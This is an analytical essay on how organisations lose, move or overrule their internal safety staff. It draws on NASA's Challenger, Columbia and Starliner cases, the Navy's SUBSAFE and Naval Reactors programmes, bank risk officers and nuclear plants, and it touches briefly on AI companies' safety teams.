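# When companies lose, move or overrule their internal safety staff: precedents from NASA to the AI companies

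## What internal safety staff do, and the ways they lose influence

Many companies that make dangerous or widely used products employ people whose main job is to find and limit the harm those products could do. A spacecraft builder calls them safety engineers, a bank calls them risk officers, a social network has an integrity team, and AI companies have had teams for "safety", "ethics" and "alignment". The general term for such a group is an internal safety function. Companies set these groups up, pay for them and often advertise them. The same companies then dissolve them, move them under a different manager or launch the product over their objections often enough that the pattern needs explaining. Some safety functions have kept real power for decades, so the decline is not inevitable, which raises the question of what protected them.

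### Who answers to whom, and who can say no

Safety staff mostly do review work. They write technical standards, grant or refuse exceptions to them, check whether a product is ready to launch and decide which odd test results count as problems. Whether anyone has to listen to them depends a good deal on their reporting line, the chain of managers who set the team's budget, pay and promotions. A safety engineer whose boss is also responsible for the launch date has to persuade the person who decides their raises and has the most to lose from a delay.

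Internal auditors, who check whether a firm's controls work as described, normally report to the board of directors rather than to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends that the companies building the most capable AI models copy this arrangement, but warns that senior management can still capture the auditors.

A good reporting line gets a warning heard, but it does not settle who decides. Stop authority is the formal power to block or delay a launch, product or trade, as opposed to the right to advise. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the internal Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's rules: the group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Leaders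 may in practice accept everything the group recommends, but they don't have to. At the other extreme is a technical authority, a body outside project management that owns the technical requirements and alone may waive them, so a project manager who wants an exception must ask it for one.

Companies also have to choose where to place safety staff. A central team has some distance from the product. Embedding safety staff in product or research teams lets them hear about design decisions while changes are still easy to make, but they then usually answer to the product's managers. Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, argued that a safety office needs both independence and involvement, and that the two are in tension. An office that is independent but not involved can end up far from the real decisions, compiling statistics that nobody needs.

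Woods, a safety researcher who had advised US congressional staff on reforming the safety office of the space agency NASA, also explained why the job is unstable even when nobody behaves badly. Safety staff raise questions that stop work, which Woods called "cold water". When line managers then ask for help fixing the problem without wrecking the schedule, the safety staff have little to offer, which Woods called an "empty gun", and managers learn to go round them. An accident restores the office's confidence for a while, until the memory fades and production pressure returns. Woods wanted funding that bypasses headquarters and safety leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command, but recognised that this is awkward because it asks an organisation's leaders to pay for a group whose role is to question them.

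### Five events that news reports blur

A headline about a company "losing its safety team" can refer to any of five events, and they are evidence of quite different things.

- Staff resign. This shows something about what the leavers believed, especially if they gave their reasons at the time or gave up money to go. But people also leave for better jobs, and the function may carry on unchanged with their replacements.
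- The company dismisses staff. The choice is now management's, so it is better evidence of management's priorities. Even so, a layoff that takes a tenth of every department reveals little about safety in particular. The useful comparison is with the cuts elsewhere.
- The company dissolves the team. Dissolution means ending a dedicated team, whether or not its members keep their jobs. The work may survive in other departments. The shared manager and the separate budget do not, and what matters is how the former members spend their time a year later.
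- The company moves the team to another reporting line. On the next day the same people may be doing the same work, and the move could even be a promotion. Its effects show up later, in budgets and in whose objections reach the top.
- The team stays, and managers overrule it. This is the most direct evidence about power and the hardest for outsiders to see, because the organisation chart looks exactly as before. It does not prove a mistake, since safety staff also raise false alarms.

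One event often leads to another, as when managers overrule the head of a team, who then quits. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines the choice unhappy members of an organisation face between leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Loyalty inclines them to stay. Exit weakens voice because the people who leave are often the ones who would have complained most. In one of Hirschman's examples, the most dissatisfied parents move their children from public to private schools, and school officials, having lost their loudest critics, may welcome the quiet. A company gets the same relief when its most worried safety staff resign. But managers can easily ignore a complaint from someone who will never leave, so the possibility of exit gives voice some of its force, though each employee can carry out that threat only once.

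### Five questions to put to any safety function

A function's exposure to these events depends on whom it reports to, who pays for it, whether it can stop anything, who can remove its head, and who outside the company learns when managers overrule it. Bank regulators have already considered most of these questions. *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, covers the chief risk officer. This executive oversees a financial firm's risk-taking and should be independent of those who take the risks.

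| Question | The Basel Committee's recommendation for a chief risk officer |
|---|---|
| Whom does the function report to? | The board or its risk committee, which the officer can meet without executive directors in the room |
| Who pays for it? | The bank, but the board or risk committee approves the function's budget and the officer's pay |
| Can it stop anything? | Partly: the function challenges risky decisions, and the bank should delay a new product if it cannot yet manage the risks |
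| Who can remove its head? | The board or risk committee has to approve the dismissal |
| Who outside learns when managers overrule it? | The bank should disclose the officer's removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor |

The last answer only partly answers its question. A bank that fires its risk officer should tell the public, but if executives take a risk beyond the agreed limits and the officer stays, the report goes to the board. The committee also mentions a version of stop authority, used by some banks, in which the risk officer may veto loans but not approve them, because an officer who had approved a loan would find it awkward to criticise it later. All of this is guidance, which national authorities apply as they see fit.

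### Why a firm may ignore good advice

Managers who overrule safety staff may understand the warning perfectly well. In an invented example, a company is about to release a product, and its safety staff want a delay that would cost 50 million dollars. They estimate a 1% chance that releasing now will cause 20 billion dollars of harm, and they expect the delay to remove that danger. The expected harm is 1% of 20 billion, or 200 million dollars, which is four times the cost of the delay, so for society as a whole the delay is clearly worth it.

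The company, however, compares the 50 million with the part of the harm that it would pay for. If it bears 20% of the harm, its expected loss is 40 million and it releases, while at 50% its expected loss is 100 million and it waits. The threshold is 25%. A share as low as 20% can arise without any trickery, because a company worth 4 billion dollars cannot pay more than a fifth of a 20-billion-dollar loss, whatever a court orders.

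In real disputes, people usually also disagree about the 1% chance of disaster. If executives put it at 0.2%, the expected harm drops to 40 million, and releasing looks right even to a company that would pay for all of it. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether executives honestly disagreed about the probability or chose to release because others would pay for some of the harm.

### The first safety departments

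American industry in the early twentieth century provides a rough test of how much it matters what share of the harm a firm bears. In *Safety First*, a 1997 history of work accidents, Aldrich attributes the danger of nineteenth-century American workplaces partly to a legal system that minimised employers' responsibility. Courts usually denied damages if the worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow employee. Surveys from around 1900, which Aldrich summarises elsewhere, found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

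A federal liability law of 1908 raised the cost of a railroad worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and between 1911 and 1921 forty-four states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Large firms set up safety departments run by engineers. Injuries in the steel industry fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39. Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting the long decline, but says lower staff turnover and factory electrification also helped.

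However, US Steel, the industry's largest company, set up its safety programme before the wave of state compensation laws. Its safety officials began meeting annually in 1906, and in 1908 it created a Central Committee of Safety that could set rules for the plants and inspect them. It spent about $750,000 a year on improvements. The US Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations* points to other motives, namely bad publicity, growing unions, better accident records, and weaker competition that left money to spare. *Safety Movement, Employment Management, and Labor* (Ueno, 1994) recounts that the chief safety inspectors led the programme at one of the company's Chicago mills.

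The US Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* reports that US Steel's accident rate fell 43% in a few years, but casts doubt on whether compensation improved safety by making accidents more expensive for employers. Insurance premiums were so low that a good safety record saved an employer little, and visits from the insurers' inspectors probably did more. Aldrich's account of small companies partly supports this: they paid much the same premium whatever their record, and they improved less. That roughly fits the cost argument, since premiums that don't depend on accidents give employers no reason to prevent them, but cost was clearly only one of several pressures.

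The new departments also gained little rank. According to *Liberalism at Work*, a critical history of American workplace safety policy, health and safety directors ranked below plant and personnel managers before 1970. One union member told Congress that his plant's safety committee easily got small things fixed but had great difficulty when the repair was expensive. Aldrich adds that safety got worse during booms, when factories ran at full capacity and hired many new workers. The departments survived, but they had less influence when their advice was more expensive to follow.

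### Offices that exist for show

Even a weak safety office can give a company legitimacy. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many departments and policies, including safety programmes, because laws, courts and public opinion treat them as the mark of a responsible organisation. Following the rules strictly would often get in the way of production, so organisations let their daily work diverge from their formal structure. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In safety, it means keeping a policy or office for outside approval while daily work goes on without it.

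The symptoms they list are that managers inspect little, goals become vague, and information about results goes missing, as when hospitals record that they treated patients and try to ignore how many they cured. This can happen without a conspiracy, while most people inside act in good faith and assume that everyone else is doing their job.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, a safety office's survival is weak evidence that it has any power. Their argument probably applies best to dangers that are hard to measure, because they expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge. A steel mill can count its injuries every month, but if a company's worst risk is a single catastrophe in thirty years, a safety office with little effect on its work could go unnoticed until the catastrophe came.

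### The cases that leave a record

Most detailed knowledge of overruled safety staff comes from investigations, and investigators with the power to demand internal documents usually arrive after a disaster. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Prologue*, observe that efforts to improve safety have nearly always started from past accidents. Hindsight then makes the warning signs look obvious, though Woods describes them as scattered and ambiguous beforehand.

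If a hundred companies faced the choice in the invented example and all of them overruled their safety staff and released, on average one would have a disaster, followed by an inquiry and several books. The other ninety-nine would face no inquiry, although their decisions were just as bad for society. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would conclude that overruling safety staff always ends in disaster, when the true figure is one in a hundred. The record also leaves out launches that safety staff rightly stopped, since no accident followed.

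Well-documented cases can show how safety staff lost their influence and what they knew at the time. Estimating how often overruling them does harm requires comparing many firms, including firms where nothing went wrong, as researchers have done for auditors and bank risk officers.

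## NASA's safety offices from 1963 to the Columbia accident

NASA is a US government agency rather than a company, but few organisations have left such a full record of what happened to their safety staff. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), which investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, devoted a chapter to those staff, *The Silent Safety Program*. The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 led to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* that same year. Both investigations found that NASA's safety offices had once been stronger.

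The case suggests that organisations can neglect safety even when they would suffer the harm themselves. In an accident, NASA would lose its own astronauts, one of its few spacecraft and possibly the whole programme.

### Offices that the programmes paid for

NASA briefly had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s. The human spaceflight programme paid for it, and by 1963 it had disappeared from the organisation charts. For the next few years, contractors and project offices handled the safety of their own work, an arrangement the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a "loose federation".

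In January 1967 a capsule fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Congress then required NASA to set up separate safety and reliability offices at its headquarters and at the centres that ran human spaceflight. The agency's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, but the offices still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding.

Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise the head of NASA on hazards. The law allowed up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA, so most of the panel did not depend on the agency for a career. But the panel had little power. The law required it to review the studies and plans that NASA referred to it, its staff were NASA employees, and it could advise against a launch but not stop one. By 1986 its members had looked at a wide range of subjects, including the shuttle's tyres,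 brakes and spare parts, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that they had ever examined the booster joint whose failure destroyed *Challenger*.

The arrangement seems to have worked for a while. The commission described the Apollo-era safety programme as extensive and redundant, meaning that several groups checked for the same problems. But nothing in the programme's structure protected it once managers came to believe they needed less of it.

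### Cuts once the shuttle was "operational"

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After four test flights, NASA declared it "operational" in late 1982, and managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Headquarters reorganised its safety staff several times. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the booster rockets, lost safety staff through attrition. Meanwhile, the number of flights rose, and each flight produced more unexpected results to track.

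By the time of the *Challenger* launch, the chief engineer had a staff of 20. The Rogers Commission found that one spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

The centres had many more safety staff, but their reporting lines were poor. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which prepared shuttles for launch, most safety offices answered to the managers in charge of that work. Johnson Space Center in Houston, which ran the shuttle programme, had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

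The Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel disappeared almost unnoticed. NASA set it up in 1974 to bring together engineers, project managers and astronauts to identify dangers to the crew. It met 24 times up to 1978. NASA had intended it to last only through design and flight testing, and by 1980 it had effectively stopped work. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that took on neither its members nor its functions. The commission concluded that the shuttle programme had no focal point for flight safety from then on.

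Safety managers also helped weaken the system. Until 1983, project offices such as Marshall's had to report safety problems and trends to the programme managers at Johnson. Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance proposed dropping most of that requirement, and later said the old rules were not productive for an operational shuttle. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to those programme managers.

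### The booster joint and the night before the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, traces the fault to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief signed, one in 1978 warning of catastrophic failure and one in 1979 objecting more strongly. The commission found no reply to either. When hot gas began to damage the rings in flight, NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

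Ray was a design critic and not a member of the safety staff, whose job was to notice the pattern of O-ring problems. This type of joint had one O-ring problem in the first nine shuttle flights, but more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, had one. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the Rogers Commission that the data "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles it, but nobody had done so. Problem reports still listed the joint as having a working backup seal more than three years after Marshall's managers had accepted that it did not.

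On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the next morning's launch because the forecast was colder than anything in their experience and they worried that the cold would affect the O-rings. That evening, 34 people at three sites argued about the delay by telephone for two and a half hours. The engineers wanted no launch below 53°F (about 12°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, asked whether they expected him to wait until April.

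The engineers lacked the data to make a strong case. They had seen alarming damage after a cold launch a year earlier, but nobody had tested how temperature affected erosion of the rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that he could not quantify his concern, but that conditions were moving in the wrong direction. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that NASA had asked them to prove that this one was unsafe.

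Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. A senior vice president told the managers present to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers voted to accept the risk, without giving the engineers a vote. When the conference resumed, a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected testified later that management's authority had intimidated them and that they were used to leaving such decisions to managers. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

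Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers under pressure from NASA, an important customer. NASA accepted the company's revised advice and did not formally overrule the engineers itself.

Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference, and none belonged to the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Rogers Commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but prevention probably depended more on safety work in the previous two years than on who attended that evening. A representative from Marshall's quality office would have had no trend analysis to present, and would have worked for the director responsible for the hardware. A proper analysis would have shown everyone on the call that the joint was already getting worse, though it would not have settled the question about cold.

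### A new headquarters office with the old funding

The commission wanted a safety office whose head reported directly to the NASA administrator, had direct authority over safety throughout the agency and was independent of the programmes. In July 1986 the administrator, James Fletcher, created a headquarters Office of Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance and abolished the post of chief engineer. The new office soon began studying in-flight problems, overtime and shortages of spare parts.

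NASA's headquarters safety office had the right title and a senior position in the agency, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it lacked the authority and independence the Rogers Commission had asked for. Its head set policy, gave advice and coordinated safety work, but had no direct authority over the people who carried it out. The safety offices at the field centres still depended on other programmes and centres for their funding.

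In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still did not have "an independent and effective safety organization", because its field safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It also reported that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would ensure their independence. NASA had still not introduced central funding in 2003. Each programme "bought" safety services from a centre, so its budget affected how much checking it received.

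In 1996 NASA began handing most of the shuttle's day-to-day work to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor would oversee production and safety. NASA moved from "oversight" to "insight", which meant relying more on reviews and statistics than on its own inspections. The agency cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half and lost much of its safety expertise. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the change that November and found no unacceptable new risks.

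Later reviewers were more concerned about safety at NASA. In 1999, after several close calls, an independent team commissioned by NASA to examine the shuttle warned that the programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk, and that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed three "keys" for certifying a launch, held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body, which would have given each of them the authority to stop a launch. The Columbia board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations.

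NASA had a safety office at every level, but the reporting lines had become confused, and one person at Johnson represented several of these offices. The head of the centre's shuttle safety division was also the shuttle programme's safety manager and represented headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch, this person organised a review for headquarters that covered, among other things, their own work.

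### How safety staff handled the foam

Pieces of insulating foam sometimes broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch, which the design rules did not allow. The first known loss of foam from a ramp near a strut that attached the shuttle to the tank happened in 1983. NASA repaired the shuttle's damaged tiles, closed the case and kept flying.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same place damaged one of the boosters. A group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. The programme's managers had classified every earlier loss of ramp foam they knew of that way. This time they refused and asked for a study, whose deadline eventually slipped past two more missions, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

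At the review before the first of the two launches, the headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam would stay on. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation a "sleight-of-hand". The calculation left out three earlier foam losses and counted flights without usable photographs as flights without a loss. The board also included two losses that NASA had missed at the time, along with *Columbia*'s own, and estimated that foam came off on about 10% of flights, ten times the rate implied by the safety office's figure.

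NASA's most senior safety official did question the reasons for flying at that review, and the participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". This was more honest, since they were admitting that a danger existed, but it did not change the tank or the launch date.

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. On the seventh day of the flight, a manager in the headquarters safety office telephoned two safety officials about a possible request. One replied that he had heard the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's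 managers.

NASA cancelled its request to the military for pictures within 90 minutes of making it. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, but had not asked the engineers who were studying the strike. Those engineers now had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. They relied partly on a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model could reliably handle, and safety staff did not challenge its use either. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. *Columbia* broke up and its seven astronauts died.

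No safety representative took part in the crucial discussion in 1986. Safety staff did attend the meetings at all the main levels in 2003, but the board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

### The normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist whom the Columbia board consulted, had written a 1996 book about the *Challenger* decision. She called what had happened in both cases the normalisation of deviance, a gradual process in which people come to treat a departure from the design rules as normal because nothing terrible follows from it.

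The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how this worked for both the O-rings and the foam. The design did not allow for any damage, so the first damage was a warning. Engineers analysed it, decided that the shuttle could tolerate it, and allowed the next flight. That decision changed the standard. Similar damage on later flights seemed to confirm the analysis, and slightly worse damage widened the range that people regarded as normal. Engineers examined the incidents one at a time, often with trouble-free flights in between, and each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it.

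A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a flaw destroyed one shuttle in every 50 flights on average, NASA would still have about a 60% chance of completing 25 flights without a loss. NASA flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

Under this explanation, NASA's managers mostly believed that the shuttle's known flaws were minor, and the Columbia board found no need to assume that they had knowingly traded lives for a launch date. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, had compared shuttle launches to Russian roulette. The board objected to the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the gun may be loaded. Managers had stopped launches, sometimes for months, over problems that they did consider serious, such as faulty wiring. Schedule and budget still influenced which problems received time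 and money.

If that is right, the usual remedy of an independent safety office may not always help. Such an office can stop managers from ignoring a danger that its own staff recognise, but the staff may have learned the same mistaken view of the risk from the same reports and successful flights. NASA's record offers some support for this. The 99% estimate came from headquarters, where the safety staff were furthest from the shuttle programme's control, and in 1983 a safety director proposed cutting problem reporting.

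But NASA never really tested an independent office. Its safety staff lacked the money and people to do their own detailed analyses, so they usually had to work from the programme's. Outsiders were better at recognising one bad habit. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel told NASA in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as operational when it was not, and the 1999 team made the same point. However, the panel had not examined the booster joint, and the board's account of the 1999 findings does not mention foam. Marshall engineers who had studied the test results closely identified the joint's flaw years before it killed anyone. People probably need that kind of knowledge to detect a specific fault, and they need a position that managers cannot ignore to act on it.

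The board tried to combine the two. Drawing on the Navy's submarine programmes, it recommended a technical authority with funding directly from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control waivers, carry out its own hazard analyses and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

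## Safety authority backed by law: the nuclear navy, nuclear plants and NASA after 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for organisations whose safety staff had real power, and two of its three examples were in the US Navy. One Navy programme certifies that submarines can survive flooding. The other controls the submarines' reactors and dates back to the first nuclear-powered warship, the *Nautilus*. By 2003 both had outlasted many changes of leadership and budget, which makes them the strongest evidence that an internal safety role can last.

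### How SUBSAFE works

Two months after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, its flooding prevention and recovery programme, to work out how its requirements for certifying submarines had to change. The Navy restricted how deep a boat could dive and how it could manoeuvre until the boat was recertified. Anyone who wanted full use of a boat therefore had to get the safety work done first. Nobody had to prove that an uncertified boat was dangerous, as shuttle engineers had been asked to do for a flight.

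A central organisation is responsible for the design and process requirements. The Columbia board found them clear and achievable, and requirements that nobody can meet lead to repeated exceptions. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the group with final authority over technical requirements and the group that verifies compliance. The verifiers also check independently that each critical requirement has been met.

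The Navy's safety assessments are deterministic, which means they check whether a submarine can withstand a specified event, while probabilistic assessments estimate how likely a failure is. People can distort either kind, but a fixed pass mark makes it harder to rely on a figure like the 99% that NASA's safety office calculated for the shuttle's foam.

The nuclear navy's safety authority sometimes disrupts the fleet's plans, even when there has been no accident. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, questioned a member of the Columbia board about the report, one of the Safety Board's own members said that fleet commanders sometimes cannot have a ship where and when they want it because the engineering organisation has told them to fix something.

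The Navy also reminds the programme's employees why it exists. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, an account of a congressional hearing held after the Columbia report, describes annual training for all of them about the *Thresher*. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the hearing that the Navy had not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem since the *Thresher*. His claim covers only certified boats and only some causes of loss, and it leaves out the *Scorpion*, which the Navy lost in 1968. Even so, it is a good record for a programme that was then forty years old.

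### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's reactors from the first research to the disposal of the radioactive material. The fleet runs the reactors day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

The director of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years, so a fleet commander or contractor who dislikes a decision can't easily wait for a more agreeable successor. The long term also preserves knowledge, as does recording the reason for every technical requirement. An engineer who wants to drop a requirement twenty years later can find out what it was for.

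The programme's leaders ask for dissent, and if a discussion produces no minority opinion, they expect management to examine the question harder. Contractors make their technical recommendations in formal written reports that other engineers have reviewed, and headquarters is not supposed to influence them. NASA had taken silence for agreement before the *Challenger* accident, and since 1996 Naval Reactors has taught the lessons of that accident to more than 5,000 of its own people.

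At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the reactor requirements are also responsible for safety. They are independent of the programme managers, who have to worry about cost and schedule. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director of Naval Reactors in 2003, told the congressional hearing that he was also the programme's chief safety officer and heard about every safety problem as it happened. The organisation is therefore not an independent safety office, and its approach differs from NASA's after *Challenger*, which was to create a senior but weak safety office.

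By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. If accidents happened on average once every 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would have had only about a 5% chance of going that long without one, so the true rate was probably lower.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the way the Navy organised its safety work. The Columbia board gave some of the credit to reactor design and some to relentless training. The board also picked its examples because they had succeeded, so we cannot tell from them how often an equally powerful technical authority fails.

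### Two launch failure rates

The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. The government has funded the corporation since 1960 to support government space programmes, and in 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff. They follow a launch from the design requirements to the review after the flight. Before lift-off, the corporation sends the Air Force a letter stating that it has independently verified that the rocket is ready. It has no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% with this checking, against 14.6% for commercial launches, and attributed the difference to the corporation's involvement.

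The fivefold difference does not come from a controlled comparison. The two groups may have flown different rockets at different stages of development, and new rockets fail more often than proven ones. A customer willing to pay thousands of people to check its launches probably also spends more on the rockets. Luck matters too, because launches are few. In a series of 50, each failure adds two percentage points to the failure rate.

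A member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board pointed out that NASA's own uncrewed launches had done even better than 2.9%. They also had independent engineers checking the rocket manufacturers, but these engineers worked inside NASA. According to this member, the launch programme had to press NASA's science organisations to lend the engineers and hide the arrangement from budget-cutters. If that is right, independent checking can work without an outside corporation, but it can also work well for years without having a secure place in the budget.

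### Private owners with a nuclear licence

Unlike the Navy's reactors, many American nuclear power plants belong to companies with shareholders. Federal rules limit how those companies can treat their quality staff. Criterion I of Appendix B to the reactor licensing rules (10 CFR Part 50) requires that the people responsible for quality assurance have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to do their work.

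Executives at most companies can move a safety team under a product manager whenever they like, but a nuclear plant operator would break federal rules if a reorganisation left its quality staff without enough authority. The rule applies to every operator, so no company can legally gain an advantage over the others by weakening its quality staff.

But a legal right to authority does not guarantee that managers will respect the people who use it. In 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required outside monitoring of how the owner of the Millstone plants in Connecticut treated employees who raised concerns. The written rule had evidently not been enough there. Unlike NASA in 1986, the nuclear industry had an outside body that could order a change once internal arrangements had failed. Such an order also addresses how employees are treated in the months after a complaint, which no organisation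 chart can show.

### NASA tries to copy the Navy

The Columbia board wanted NASA to have a technical authority modeled on the Navy's. A. J. Eggenberger, vice chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, objected almost immediately that safety is the job of the engineers running a project. He argued that if a separate body had to approve every waiver, the engineers might pass their problems to it and neglect their own analysis. He also thought that someone at the top must be able to say yes or no, or nobody was in charge.

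Major General John Barry, who had served on the Columbia board, replied that the programme manager would remain responsible for each launch and that many decisions would need no waiver. The separate authority existed because NASA had sometimes approved waivers based on presentation slides, without a proper technical analysis. Barry's answer addresses the first worry better than the second. Naval Reactors largely avoids both because the same people make up its technical authority and its engineering organisation.

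Barry also said the board had not made the new authority a condition for flying the shuttle again because changing the culture would take years. The board was confident that NASA could fly safely in the short term but less confident about what would happen later.

In September 2003, the month after the Columbia report came out, the whole Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned. At a congressional hearing, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that NASA's early reorganisation plans fell well short. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the Columbia investigation, discussed a recent dispute over whether NASA should have sent a crew to the International Space Station. He said that the system had not dealt with the problem by itself, and he did not want to depend on senior managers stepping in once cost and schedule pressure returned.

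The panel, which existed by act of Congress, continued after its members left. An office created by an administrator could have disappeared quietly at that point, as the shuttle's Crew Safety Panel had in 1981. According to NASA's page on the panel, Congress gave it a further duty after the accident, to report annually to the agency and to Congress on NASA's compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations.

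NASA set up an independent technical authority and redesigned it around 2006. By 2024 it had more than one, including a health and medical authority that managed astronauts' exposure limits. The system faced its hardest public test since *Columbia* that summer.

### The Starliner flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule first launched with a crew on 5 June 2024. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew it by hand while controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and it docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for about two months over whether the astronauts could safely come home in it. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

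The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised the decision. The panel had watched NASA's flight readiness reviews and thought the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice". In its view, NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe rather than making dissenters prove it was unsafe. If that is right, the agency had corrected its worst mistake of 1986 and 2003.

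The inquiry that NASA commissioned in February 2025 found a less healthy process. Its investigators conducted 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes the 312-page report at length, some interviewees felt NASA had been expected to show that Starliner was unsafe. Some saw the optimistic presentations by Boeing and NASA's commercial crew managers as lobbying. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings.

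The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because panel members had attended formal reviews and spoken to leaders, while the investigators also asked engineers what it had been like to disagree. People can have a say in the final decision and still suffer for speaking up. Interviews after a troubled mission may overrepresent grievances, but several people complained about conduct without being prompted.

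The decisions before the launch are more worrying. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. In the five years before that flight, the programme had spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so for most of that time it had an approaching launch date to protect.

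NASA had also waived a requirement for how many failures the crew capsule's own thrusters had to tolerate. In the same report that praised the process, the panel wrote that it could not tell how NASA had made this decision, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. Under a working technical authority, whoever owns the requirement grants the waiver and records why, so it is clear how the decision was made. One of those thrusters failed on the way home. If the only remaining backup had also failed, any crew on board would have died.

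So the system stopped a dangerous return but not a questionable launch, and the alternatives in the two cases were quite different. By August a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home, and Starliner had already met the main goals that needed a crew on board. Refusing to launch would have meant another delay for a programme whose managers badly wanted to fly. As in the early factory safety departments, safety advice carried less weight when it was expensive to follow.

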